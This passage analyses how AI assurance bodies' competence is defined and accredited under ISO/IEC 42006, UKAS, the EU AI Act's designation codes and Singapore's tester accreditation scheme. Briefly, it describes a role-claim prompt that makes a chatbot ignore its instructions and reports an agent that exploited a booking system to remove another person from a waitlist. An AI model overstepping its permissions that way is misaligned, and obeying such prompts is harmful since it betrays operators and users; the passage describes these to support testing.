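The certifier must also set criteria for each "technical area" within a client's certificate. A technical area can be a field of AI (such as computer vision or natural language processing), an application (such as fraud detection or automated vehicles), or a combination of the two. This is close to defining the scope of competence by modality and deployment domain. The certifier can define the areas itself unless a certification scheme does so. If it used only fields of AI, it could group a healthcare chatbot and a coding agent under natural language processing, although an expert in one may know little about the other. The standard's examples of technical areas do not include levels of capability or categories of risk such as cyberattacks.

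Every member of the audit team needs knowledge of AI, management systems, auditing and the client's sector, but the members can divide the technical aspects of the client's work among themselves. Together they must cover risk management, impact assessment, data quality, bias, software development and machine learning methods. They must also be able to trace a serious incident back to the relevant part of the management system.

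Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, at least four years' work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's experience related to AI systems. NABCB also lists 24 hours of training and recent auditing experience, meaning ten days of audits or three complete audits in the last five years. A data protection officer who had spent a year writing policies for a company's AI tools could probably meet the work requirement without having tested a model.

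Team leaders have to gain experience under someone who has done at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. For up to two years after 2025, information security audits can count instead, presumably because few people had yet audited an AI management system.

The certifier must check all of this before it gives an auditor responsibility. A competent evaluator must watch each new auditor conduct an audit, and the certifier must continue to observe its auditors periodically. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids outsourcing, though a certifier may contract individual outside auditors and experts. For example, it could hire a red-teamer to advise the audit team but not hand the audit to the red-teamer's firm.

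### What BSI's accreditation covers

The British Standards Institution (BSI) is the national standards body and also has a large certification business. On 17 November 2025, BSI (2025) announced that it was the first certification body to gain UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. It also had accreditation for this work from the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA), UKAS's Dutch counterpart, and now lists a third from the American accreditor ANAB.

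UKAS assessed BSI's technical capability and management system during and after a pilot programme. It carried out witnessed assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India during the pilot. The first group had seven certification bodies, and another 12 were working on their applications. Two others from the first group, LRQA and ISOQAR, have since gained accreditation. LRQA announced its own, and Manufacturing Chemist (2026) reported ISOQAR's in March.

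UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for BSI describes the AI scope with only four roles that a client may have (developer, provider, user and producer) and two BSI documents. It doesn't divide the scope by field of AI, business sector or type of system, so a company that makes fraud detection software can't tell from it whether BSI has auditors who understand fraud detection. For ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, the same schedule lists 38 sectors and excludes nuclear generation from one of them. For medical devices, it lists individual methods of sterilisation. IT service management, like AI, has an undivided scope, given in a single line.

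A short scope is partly defensible, because checking whether staff follow a procedure is much the same job in a bank and in a hospital. However, ISO/IEC 42006 requires separate criteria for technical areas. BSI has to define those criteria and UKAS has to assess how it does so, but customers do not see them in the schedule. By contrast, a steel laboratory's customers can look up the highest carbon content its accreditation covers.

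BSI's accreditation does not cover tests of a model's behaviour, for which a laboratory would normally seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025. The publicity made this distinction harder to see. UKAS, for example, described ISO/IEC 42001 as a framework for "ensuring that systems are safe", but a certificate cannot show that a system is safe.

### BSI's assessments of AI products

BSI also sells assessments of AI products. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reported new schemes in October for high-risk biometric systems, the performance of large language models, and product risk management. Of the three, BSI describes only the biometric scheme as accredited in its list of AI services.

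BSI (2026) announced in March that the RvA had granted that accreditation on a temporary basis. It covers assessments under the EU's AI Act of systems that identify people at a distance, infer emotions, or sort people by physical or behavioural attributes. This scope is much more precise than a list of client roles, because it states the system's inputs and what the system does with them. But *BSI's EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* describes the work as evaluating technical documentation, quality management systems and supporting evidence. The accreditation therefore seems to be mainly for judging a provider's evidence, and less for producing new test results.

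The language-model scheme is closest to what third-party evaluators of AI models do. BSI tests a model that a client has adapted for its own use, and measures the quality and safety of the outputs against defined criteria. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* lists the three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 among the reasons to choose this service. Those accreditations are for auditing management systems, so they provide little evidence that BSI can test a language model.

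UKAS accredits product certification separately, under ISO/IEC 17065. In June 2026, the main product list in BSI's schedule for that standard (UKAS, *Schedule of Accreditation*, 2026) included roofing slates, riding helmets and internet-connected home devices, but no AI systems. BSI's flexible scope under this schedule covers only new versions of listed standards and equivalent standards for which BSI has already demonstrated competence. BSI very probably could not have used it to add language models, though UKAS may have extended the schedule since June.

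An older BSI service, AI Performance, tests algorithms for performance, robustness and fairness. The methods in BSI's *About AI Performance* include international standards for measuring classification accuracy, bias and biometric performance. These standards suit systems whose outputs can be checked against a right answer better than open-ended chatbots. BSI gave one client, iVolution, a "Letter of Confirmation" for completing the assessment.

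Corsight, a facial recognition company, has been through both kinds of assessment. According to Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body*, BSI tested the software on controlled datasets, checked it for bias and examined how well it performed on degraded data. Corsight also has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which the article wrongly calls an "accreditation".

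### The government's plan for a profession

ISO/IEC 42001 audits are one of many services in the British assurance market. In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to raise the quality of the whole market: certifying or registering individuals with the right skills, certifying the processes that firms use, such as bias audits, and accrediting the firms themselves.

Process certification would make services more consistent, and firms could use the certification to sell abroad because it rests on international standards. But many firms tailor their work to each client and combine several processes. Approval can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took six months to a year on average. The government worried that certifying a method would imply a consensus that did not exist and make it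 harder for firms to update their methods.

Officials thought it would be hard to write general accreditation requirements for firms that offer such different services, and there were few standards to accredit them against. They suggested that certifying the firms' management systems might be the most feasible option in the near term, though this would show little about technical skill.

The government chose to start by certifying individuals because it judged the market too immature for the other two options. Firms could use the certificates to show that they employ qualified people, and newcomers would have a clearer way into the field. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals, but the government thought it too early for a regulated professional body, so its plan began with preparatory work.

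These reasons are not entirely convincing. If experts don't agree on how to test an AI system, they will also struggle to agree on what a qualified tester should know. Starting with individuals makes more sense for skills that change slowly, such as statistics and risk management, than for eliciting the abilities of the latest agents. The variety of services is a problem for accreditation only if the requirements have to contain all the technical detail. They don't have to, since laboratories that test products as different as steel and jam can share one standard, with the detail set out in each laboratory's scope of accreditation.

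A consortium of professional bodies and organisations involved in standards and accreditation, led by a partner that the government would nominate, was to prepare for the planned assurance profession. Its first-year work included developing a voluntary code of ethics. It would also help to develop a skills and competencies framework and list the information that assurance firms need from their clients. A certification or registration scheme would come later, possibly starting with AI auditors because auditing was relatively mature. The government cited the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a general professional standard and separate specialisms that help employers find the right expert.

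The government had already studied auditors' skills with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Their study found that every audit role requires knowledge of risks, regulation, ethics and particular sectors. Technical assessors also need a deeper understanding of complex AI, while governance auditors need more skill in leadership and strategy. Firms mostly trained their own auditors because the relevant courses were expensive and had little practical use. A framework based on these findings could help customers distinguish someone who can audit a company's procedures from someone who can test its model.

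The roadmap also included an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. The roadmap did not cover the government's own testing of advanced models, which the AI Security Institute carries out. GOV.UK now labels the roadmap as a document of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". The label identifies which ministers made the commitments, but does not cancel them or require the new government to keep them.

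### What practitioners think of a profession

Groves and colleagues, who work at the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and the Center for Democracy and Technology in the United States, asked practitioners what would make assurance work well. The interviewees had experience of audits, model evaluations, technical standards or training. They broadly agreed that assurance should check claims about the performance and risks of AI systems, and that it requires technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management.

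Interviewees disagreed about how much of each skill a practitioner needs and how to apply it. This makes it hard to write an exam, because "technical knowledge" could mean being able to read a benchmark report or to build the benchmark. They also disagreed about who should run certification, and some doubted that certification would make assurance more effective. Some wanted standards to make the work clearer and more consistent, while others had found that standards limited what they could examine.

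Fifteen interviews can reveal these disagreements but are too few to show how common each view is. Some interviewees also had a commercial interest, since a profession with entry requirements would affect who could compete with them. Interviewees expected regulation and market demand to be the main drivers of professionalisation, so a voluntary British certificate might attract few people unless customers or the law required it.

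### Whether competence belongs to people or firms

Suppose the only three people at an evaluation firm who can test agents leave to work for a developer. If they hold personal certificates, they take them along, and customers can see that the firm no longer employs a certified agent tester. If the firm itself is accredited, its accreditation remains in force until UKAS acts. The firm has to report the departures, but it has a reason to delay if reporting them might lose it business.

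Personal certificates do not cover the resources an evaluator's firm provides. To test a coding agent, an evaluator needs a sandbox, a scaffold, unpublished tasks, a computing budget and colleagues who check the results. Even a very skilled tester who moves to an employer without these might take months to produce a valid result. Auditing a management system requires far less equipment, so personal certification should work better for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors than for people who test frontier models.

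Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier typically appoints a "competent group" for each job, because one person may not have all the skills. The accreditor examines how the certifier puts its teams together and watches a sample of them at work, but does not approve each team. This system depends on the certifier knowing what its own people can't do, so it is worrying that the standard sets the lowest requirements for those who choose the team.

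The hardest case is a team that a firm assembles for a single job. If a firm that tests healthcare chatbots hires two freelance hackers for six weeks, it has their skills only for those weeks. Their certificates would show that each is competent, but not that they can work with the firm's staff and systems. After they leave, the firm may be unable to repeat the test or defend the report unless the freelancers recorded which tools they gave the agent and why they stopped each run when they did.

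ISO/IEC 42006 also requires certifiers to have insurance, or an equivalent, against the cost of their mistakes, with cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. A freelancer could hardly obtain enough cover to audit a large AI developer, and small firms would struggle too.

The two approaches can probably be combined. NABCB lists recognised qualifications and, where applicable, auditor registration among the ways a certifier can show that its auditors are competent. A British professional certificate could therefore become part of the evidence for accreditation. For firms that test models, an accreditor could also name the key staff for each line of the scope. If those staff left, the firm would have to suspend that line until the accreditor had watched their replacements do the work. This would be hard on small evaluators, since one resignation could stop much of their business. But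 their customers already depend on one or two people, and this arrangement would at least make them aware of it.

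## The EU AI Act: designating notified bodies by type of AI system

BSI's accreditation for biometric systems prepares it to act as a notified body under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Some high-risk systems need an assessment by a notified body under the Act. A conformity assessment body is any organisation that tests, inspects or certifies against stated requirements, and it becomes a notified body when a member state designates it for work under an EU product law. Since July 2026, the Act has included a list of 22 codes for the types of AI system that a notified body is competent to assess. The list is probably the most detailed legal attempt so far to limit assessors' competence by architecture and modality.

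### When a provider needs an outside assessor

An AI system can count as high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and biometrics. For most of these uses, the provider, usually the developer, assesses its own system. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants checks it against the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and then declares that the software complies.

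Only biometric systems may need a notified body because of their use. Even then, the provider can do the assessment itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards (European standards that give a presumption of compliance with the law) or the common specifications that the Commission can issue instead.

That option may not exist in practice. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated by its research service in October 2026, reports that the standards organisations missed two deadlines for standards on high-risk systems. Only one standard, on quality management, has appeared. If the others and the common specifications are still missing when the rules start to apply, every provider of these biometric systems will need an outside assessor. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

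A high-risk system in a regulated product goes through the procedure in that product's own law, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. Software that diagnoses disease from scans will usually need a notified body, because medical device law already requires one. Under toy law, a manufacturer may assess its own toy if it has applied harmonised standards to all the relevant risks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirmed that manufacturers keep this option when they add high-risk AI to a product, but they must then also apply harmonised standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements.

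Jacobs and colleagues, in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, criticise this reliance on product law. They argue that the resulting risk classification takes too little account of dangers specific to AI, and they doubt that some of the procedures suit AI systems. Relying on product law also affects who does the assessing. A manufacturer will go to a body that knows lifts or pressure vessels, so the Act has to ensure that this body knows AI as well.

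### What an applicant has to show

Each member state needs at least one notifying authority to assess, designate and monitor notified bodies. *Article 28* of the AI Act allows a state to give the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body. *Article 29* requires an applicant to describe the assessment work it would do and the types of AI system for which it claims to be competent, and to attach an accreditation certificate if it has one.

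Accreditation is therefore optional, but it speeds up the process. An applicant without a certificate has to submit documents that prove it meets each requirement, and the Commission and other member states then have two months to object. If the applicant has a certificate, they have two weeks. Under Article 30, the authority may notify only bodies that satisfy Article 31, and it must state the types of AI system concerned (*Article 30 Notification Procedure*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

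Article 31 sets the competence requirements, and the Omnibus left it unchanged. A notified body must always have enough technical, legal and scientific staff available who know the relevant types of AI system, data and computing, and the Act's requirements. It may subcontract specific tasks if the provider agrees, but it remains responsible for them and needs enough in-house expertise to judge the subcontractor's work. Under a rule like this, the healthcare firm that hired hackers to test a coding agent would need someone on its own staff who could tell if the hackers had tested it badly.

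These requirements are sensible but very general. HealthAI's *Translating the EU AI Act into Action* (2026) notes that medical device bodies will have to show knowledge of AI technology and data science beyond what their existing work demands. Article 31 does not specify how much knowledge they need. Unlike ISO/IEC 42006, it sets no minimum experience, and it does not require a proficiency test or a witnessed assessment. Two authorities could easily hold the same applicant to different standards. According to a document on IPEX, the EU parliaments' information exchange, the Commission has planned guidelines on assessment bodies' competences and the designation procedure. These guidelines could reduce the differences between authorities.

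Notified bodies also need practical skill in testing. If a body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can obtain access to the training and test data and, as a last resort, to the trained model. BSI (2026) objected that the Commission's original Omnibus proposal would have removed the assessment of datasets for AI in regulated products, and that bias or gaps in the data might then go undetected. The legislators restored the dataset assessment.

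So a notified body does several jobs, and a separate accreditation standard exists for each. CEN/CLC TR 17894, a technical report from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, reviews how existing methods of conformity assessment apply to AI. For the AI Act, the closest matches are roughly these:

| The notified body's task | Closest standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the provider's quality management system | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Check that the company tests every new version of its software |
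| Decide whether the system meets the Act's requirements | ISO/IEC 17065 | Judge whether the evidence supports the claimed accuracy |
| Test the system | ISO/IEC 17025 | Run the software on scans that the assessor chose |

Under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, a certifier that does its own testing must meet the relevant requirements of the laboratory standard, and one that audits management systems must meet those of the auditing standard. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065 could therefore cover product certification, testing and management system audits. TR 17894 could not serve as the basis for accreditation because it is a technical report, which provides information rather than requirements.

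### Restricting and withdrawing a designation

To add a type of AI system to its scope, a notified body repeats the application and notification procedures for that type. If the authority has good reason to think that a body no longer meets the requirements, it must investigate. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. For example, if a body lost its only specialists in image analysis, the authority could remove its right to assess image systems and leave the rest of its scope in place, just as CNAS could remove one element from a steel laboratory's scope.

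The body then has ten days to tell the affected providers. The authority also reviews the certificates the body has issued and orders it to suspend or withdraw any it should not have granted.

The Commission can also investigate a body's competence. If it finds a failure and the member state does not correct it, the Commission can itself restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. This is a useful safeguard because a certificate from one country is valid throughout the EU, and a lenient authority could attract bodies that would fail elsewhere. Bodies outside the EU can act as notified bodies only if their country has an agreement with the EU. The notified body of BSI, the British standards body, is its Dutch company.

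The Commission has a quicker sanction against notified bodies that assess biometric systems built by developers on their own general-purpose models. The EU's AI Office is responsible for assessing these systems before sale, and the Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies. If a body does the work badly, the Commission can end the arrangement immediately. BSI had asked for clear criteria for choosing among the bodies, but the adopted article contains none. The assessments cover only the finished systems. External evaluators of the underlying models work under separate arrangements.

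### The designation codes

The Commission proposed the list of codes in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the Council of member states adopted the Omnibus on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July with the list as Annex XIV. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIV* reprints the list, which has 11 codes for products, three for biometric uses and eight for technologies:

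| Code | Type of AI system |
|---|---|
| AIP 0102–0112 | AI in toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and in vitro diagnostic devices (one code each) |
| AIB 0201 | Remote biometric identification |
| AIB 0202 | Biometric categorisation |
| AIB 0203 | Emotion recognition |
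| AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert systems, search and optimisation |
| AIH 0201 | Machine learning on structured data |
| AIH 0202 | Machine learning on signals and audio |
| AIH 0203 | Machine learning on text |
| AIH 0204 | Machine learning on images and video |
| AIH 0205 | Machine learning systems that learn from their environment |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models |
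| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

The AIP and AIB codes are "vertical" and identify the product or use, while the AIH codes are "horizontal" and identify the technology. An applicant must use the list to specify its scope. The 14 vertical and 8 horizontal codes can be paired in 112 ways, although many pairs, such as emotion recognition by an expert system, will rarely occur. The list is short compared with the precedent in medical devices, where an EU group drafted 171 codes for bodies seeking designation under new rules, according to Citeline's *Over 170 Provisional Draft Codes Published For Notified Body Designation*.

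The codes use three of the five axes for bounding competence. The vertical codes represent the deployment domain, and the horizontal codes combine architecture with modality. No codes cover capability level or categories of risk such as cyberattacks. This omission is easier to defend here than it would be for frontier models, because a notified body has to judge whether a diagnostic tool is accurate and safe for its intended purpose, and seldom needs to find the most dangerous thing it could do.

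A more serious weakness is that the codes distinguish modalities only for conventional machine learning. A text chatbot, an image generator and a system that imitates voices all fall under AIH 0301, although they need different tests. The most general code thus covers the systems that evaluators have the least experience with. Unlike a steel laboratory's scope, the codes also don't specify the method or its range.

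### An example: software that reads X-rays

Suppose a company sells hospital software that looks for signs of pneumonia. A neural network examines the chest X-ray, and a second model combines its result with the patient's age, temperature and blood tests. A large language model then drafts a report for the doctor. A notified body would need four codes to assess the whole product:

- AIP 0111, because the software is a medical device.
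- AIH 0204, for the network that reads the image.
- AIH 0201, for the model that uses the table of patient data.
- AIH 0301, for the language model that writes the report.

Each technology code corresponds to a different way the product could fail. The image network might work poorly on scans from an older machine. The second model might have been trained on data from patients much sicker than those who now use it. The language model might write that the left lung is affected when the other two components found a problem in the right. An assessor who knew only image analysis could easily miss this last error, because the image network's accuracy measures would all look fine.

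The Omnibus does not explain how the codes should combine for a product like this. Its preamble states that the AIH codes "can be applied in conjunction with" the vertical ones, and that notified bodies should be fully competent for the systems they assess. The natural reading is that the body needs all four codes. It could probably subcontract some of the tests, but would still need to know enough about each technology to judge the results.

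Now suppose the company replaces all three components with one general-purpose model that takes in the X-ray and the patient's data and writes the report. AIH 0204 and AIH 0201 no longer apply, because they exclude generative AI, so the body needs only two codes. The assessment is probably harder, because the assessor can no longer test the components separately. But a body that has assessed only text chatbots could hold both required codes.

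If the company also lets the model order further scans by itself, the product becomes an agent. AIH 0401 lists agentic AI but is meant for technologies "not covered by other codes", and AIH 0301 already covers systems based on general-purpose models, so a cautious notified body would want designation for both codes.

### The dispute over the codes

The German AI Association (2026), which represents AI companies, supported the codes because they would help a company find the right assessor from the start. Without them, it might discover late in the process that a body could not handle its type of system. This is a strong argument, especially since Article 35 of the *EU AI Act* requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies and the activities each may perform. A customer should be able to learn more from this list than from UKAS's schedule for BSI.

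BDI (2026), the federation of German industries, opposed the codes and called their definitions unclear, citing AIH 0201 (structured data) and AIH 0205 (systems that learn from their environment) as examples. Its criticism of the boundaries is reasonable. A hospital alarm that reads a patient's heart rate once a minute could be processing either a signal or a table of structured data. It is also unclear whether "learn from their environment" covers only systems that learn by trial and error, or any system that updates itself after sale.

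BDI also thought that codes would add work for authorities, notified bodies and companies, and wanted to keep the existing arrangements until harmonised standards were ready. But the Act already required applicants to name the types of AI system they could assess. Without a common list, each applicant would describe these types in its own words, and customers would struggle to compare bodies. BDI proposed extending existing designations through a "gap assessment", in which the authority would check only the skills that a body had not yet demonstrated. BSI wanted something similar and proposed using the codes to identify the AI-specific skills to check. The codes are useful for this because an authority has to know which skills are required before it can tell which are missing.

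BDI's other objection is harder to answer. It asked the legislators to delete the technology codes, arguing that they would divide designations into too many parts. Suppose 20 medical device bodies gain designation, and half of them hold each of the three technology codes for the X-ray software. If the codes were distributed independently, only two or three bodies would hold all three. In practice, large bodies would probably hold most codes, so manufacturers would have more choice, but mainly among those bodies. The legislators kept the codes anyway, explaining in the preamble that a typology with several dimensions would ensure that bodies were competent for the systems they assess.

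The list of codes may also become outdated as technology changes. The Commission can add, remove or move codes through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The German AI Association considered this the right approach for a field that changes quickly. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object to a delegated act, and can extend this by another three. Notified bodies would then still have to apply for any new code. A flexible scope would be faster, but it would not cover a new type of AI that required a new competence.

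In the same paper, the association opposed naming "AI agents" in the Act's definition of an AI system, because a category based on architecture could become obsolete. The codes could also become obsolete, but an outdated code does less harm than an outdated definition, because the definition determines which systems the law covers.

Any new technology can be classified under AIH 0401, so the list is never formally incomplete, but this also makes it the least informative code. A body that received this code in 2027 by showing that it could assess software agents might still hold it in 2030, when "emerging" technology could be something its staff had never seen. The authority would have to notice this during monitoring and restrict the designation, or the Commission would have to create a more specific code in time.

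### Bodies already designated for medical devices or machinery

Many of the first applicants will probably be bodies that already assess products. The Omnibus lets them check AI requirements in those products if their existing designation included an assessment of their independence, integrity and staff competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

BSI pointed out in its comments on the proposal that authorities had checked that a medical device body's staff knew medical devices, but not AI, because the AI Act did not exist at the time. The final text adds only that the existing designation must provide evidence of the earlier assessment. Few bodies will qualify if authorities apply this requirement strictly, but if they apply it loosely, bodies will assess AI without anyone having checked that they can.

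According to the preamble, the temporary power lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules for AI in products apply. The article itself gives only the deadline for applying, so a body that applied on time might be able to continue while it waited for a decision, but the wording is unclear on this.

The Omnibus also created a single application and a unified assessment for bodies seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law. A body designated under several product laws needs to apply only once for the AI Act. But the single procedure is available only if the product law provides for it, and BSI noted that some product laws, including medical device law, did not. This condition was in the Commission's draft, and BDI asked for it to be removed, but it remained in the final text.

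Machinery bodies do not need an AI code because they will work under the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus moved machinery to the part of the AI Act that leaves most matters to product law, which is why the product codes start at 0102. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, quality management, record-keeping, monitoring and incident reports, but the Omnibus does not require the Commission to copy Article 31 or the codes. A body that assesses the AI in a factory robot may therefore face less specific checks of its AI skills than one that assesses the AI in a toy.

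### How many bodies have a designation

Probably no bodies, or very few, have been designated under the AI Act so far. Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, responded to the political agreement on the Omnibus by warning that designation could not begin until the EU and member states had adopted further implementing measures. It thought this might happen in early 2027. BSI's temporary Dutch accreditation covers the same three biometric uses as the AIB codes and should help BSI apply for designation, but it does not itself make BSI a notified body under the Act.

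The Act's rules on notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, but national governments were slow to prepare. In Germany, for example, the law that made the network regulator responsible for market surveillance under the Act took effect only on 29 July 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Before the Omnibus became law, an interviewee told Medical Device Network that the delay was due more to the lack of a working process for designating bodies than to a shortage of prepared ones.

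The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which would otherwise have started to apply in August 2026. They will now apply to biometrics and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Team-NB considered even the August 2028 date a challenge, because it leaves less than two years from early 2027 for authorities to designate bodies and for those bodies to assess products.

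There may also be too few applicants. HealthAI counted 51 notified bodies under medical device law in October 2025. Earlier that year, *Digital simplification package AI* (2025), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, cited Team-NB's finding that only about 20 of 44 such bodies planned to seek designation under the AI Act. Those plans predate the Omnibus, and the January 2028 deadline may have changed some of them. If applicants are scarce and manufacturers are waiting, notifying authorities will be under pressure to accept weak evidence of competence. The pressure will probably be greatest for generative and agentic systems, because few applicants will be able to show past assessments of them.

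## Singapore and CREST: accrediting firms that test generative AI applications

A foundation in Singapore accredited its first five AI testing firms in October 2026, while European authorities were still preparing to designate notified bodies. CREST, an international non-profit that accredits cybersecurity firms, had opened applications for a similar accreditation in August. Both schemes are for firms that test AI systems themselves, whereas BSI's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 covers audits of how a company manages AI. The two schemes focus on finished applications, such as a bank's customer service chatbot, more than on the underlying models.

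### Singapore's accreditation programme

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, runs the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP). The idea came partly from a 2025 pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the pilot dealt with whole applications because most existing work covered only foundation models, and because connecting a model to a company's data and systems adds more points of failure. The foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) lists an accreditation framework for testing among the participants' requests. EDB (2026), Singapore's economic development agency, reported that the foundation thought businesses struggled to identify capable testers because there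 was no clear definition of a qualified one.

AI TAP is open to companies that offer technical testing of generative AI applications as a service, so selling a testing tool isn't enough. The foundation set out its criteria before the launch in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. In the technical assessment, it checks the specific testing services that a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit. In the company assessment, it looks at four things:

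- Good standing, which means a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore.
- Financial sustainability.
- Operational readiness and capacity.
- Business scope, where the foundation checks that the scope a firm declares matches what it can actually do.

The check on business scope matters most for competence, but the foundation does not explain how it works. If a firm declared that it tests chatbots in English and Malay, but all its past reports were on English ones, an assessor who compared the declaration with the reports would notice the gap. But if the firm had one old report on a Malay chatbot, the assessor would need to read Malay, or watch the firm test a Malay chatbot, to judge the work.

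The other company criteria are useful to a buyer but are weak evidence of skill. Solvency matters because a bankrupt firm can't repeat a test or defend its report, but a solvent firm may still be bad at finding faults. The criterion of commitment to Singapore could also exclude a better firm from abroad.

The foundation charges no fees, to keep the barrier low for capable firms. This should help small specialists, and it means the foundation doesn't earn more by accrediting more firms. But watching a firm test a real application takes days of expert time, which the foundation would have to pay for from its own budget.

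An accreditation lasts 12 months. At renewal, the firm has to show that it is still competent, and the foundation can apply any new standards. UKAS checks the laboratories it accredits about as often, but it also makes them report significant staff changes between visits. The foundation's published criteria don't require this, so a firm that lost its only red-teamer in the second month could presumably stay on the list for another ten.

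The criteria come with several warnings. Accreditation does not guarantee that an AI system is safe. The assessment covers a defined set of risks at one point in time. It does not cover later changes, emergent risks, differences in deployment or risks from integration with third-party systems. Companies that hire an accredited tester remain responsible for deciding which risks to accept.

These warnings are much more candid than UKAS's description of ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to ensure that systems are safe. But excluding integration risks is awkward, because integration was one of the foundation's reasons for testing whole applications. For example, a hotel's chatbot might understand a guest correctly and still book the wrong night, because another company's reservation system reads 3/4 as 4 March instead of 3 April. The guest would blame the chatbot, but the warning seems to place the fault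 outside the assessment.

### What the Starter Kit covers

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a set of voluntary guidelines for applications built on large language models. IMDA drew on the pilot and on comments from more than 60 companies. The AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* list four risks, which might take these forms in a hospital's chatbot:

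- Hallucination: the chatbot invents a dose that appears nowhere in the hospital's guidelines.
- Undesirable content: it insults a patient.
- Data disclosure: it reveals another patient's test results.
- Vulnerability to adversarial prompts: a user persuades it to ignore its instructions by claiming to be the doctor in charge.

The starter kit includes guidance on choosing and designing tests, and the AI Verify Foundation's Moonshot software can run ready-made ones. The foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* gives the steps of a data disclosure test. The tester connects the application, selects the test, sets up a second language model to judge the answers (GPT-4o in the example), chooses the number of prompts and clicks "Run". The software then gives a grade from A to E.

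Almost anyone could follow these steps, so being able to run the kit is weak evidence of competence. The skill lies in decisions such as how many prompts to use. If the tester sends 50 prompts and the chatbot leaks nothing, the true leak rate could still be as high as 6%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n when n independent trials produce no failures. With 500 prompts, the limit falls to 0.6%, which would still allow 12 leaks a day in a hospital whose chatbot has 2,000 conversations a day. These limits also assume that the test prompts resemble what patients type.

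The tester also has to decide how far to trust the language model that judges the chatbot's answers. The model might miss a patient number written out in words, or count an invented name as a leak. A good tester would grade a sample by hand to check the model's grades, and would ask the hospital what it considers confidential, since a ready-made test can't include that. AI TAP will be a much better check of competence if its assessors examine decisions like these as well as the results.

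On the day the foundation named its first accredited firms, IMDA released a second toolkit, for testing agents. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reports that it covers which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, what decisions it made, and whether it stayed within its permissions. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent in Australia that was supposed to book a gym class but found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the customer got a place would have missed the removal.

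The foundation is unlikely to have assessed the first firms against a kit that came out the same day, unless it used a draft. A company that wants an agent tested should therefore ask an accredited firm what evidence it gave of its work on agents. The foundation could add the new kit to the requirements when the first accreditations come up for renewal in October 2027.

The original kit may also be useful in ordinary laboratory accreditation. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that builds on the kit and covers benchmarking and red-teaming of generative AI. If the standard is approved, an accreditor could name it in a laboratory's scope, as CNAS did with a Chinese standard for measuring carbon in steel.

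### The first five firms

The five firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports Ng's explanation that the programme recognises specific competencies, so accreditation does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system. The AI Verify Foundation likewise announced that the firms had shown competence "in their accredited AI testing services", but neither AsiaOne nor Chee reports which services those are. Knowing that accreditation is limited to specific competencies is of little use to customers unless they can look up each firm's scope, as they can for a UKAS-accredited laboratory.

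The firms' past work gives some idea of what they can do. After the pilot, the foundation set up a "sandbox" programme (unrelated to the sandboxes in which agents run) to match companies with testers. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors. Four of the five firms appear in the latest cases, which the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) lists:

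| Firm | Applications it tested |
|---|---|
| AIDX | Job matching; a chatbot that gives children and young people emotional support; emotionally responsive features in an ST Engineering product |
| Knovel | An accounting app that uses autonomous agents; a voicebot that trains medical students; a chatbot that answers managers' questions |
| Resaro | A question-and-answer tool for legal research |
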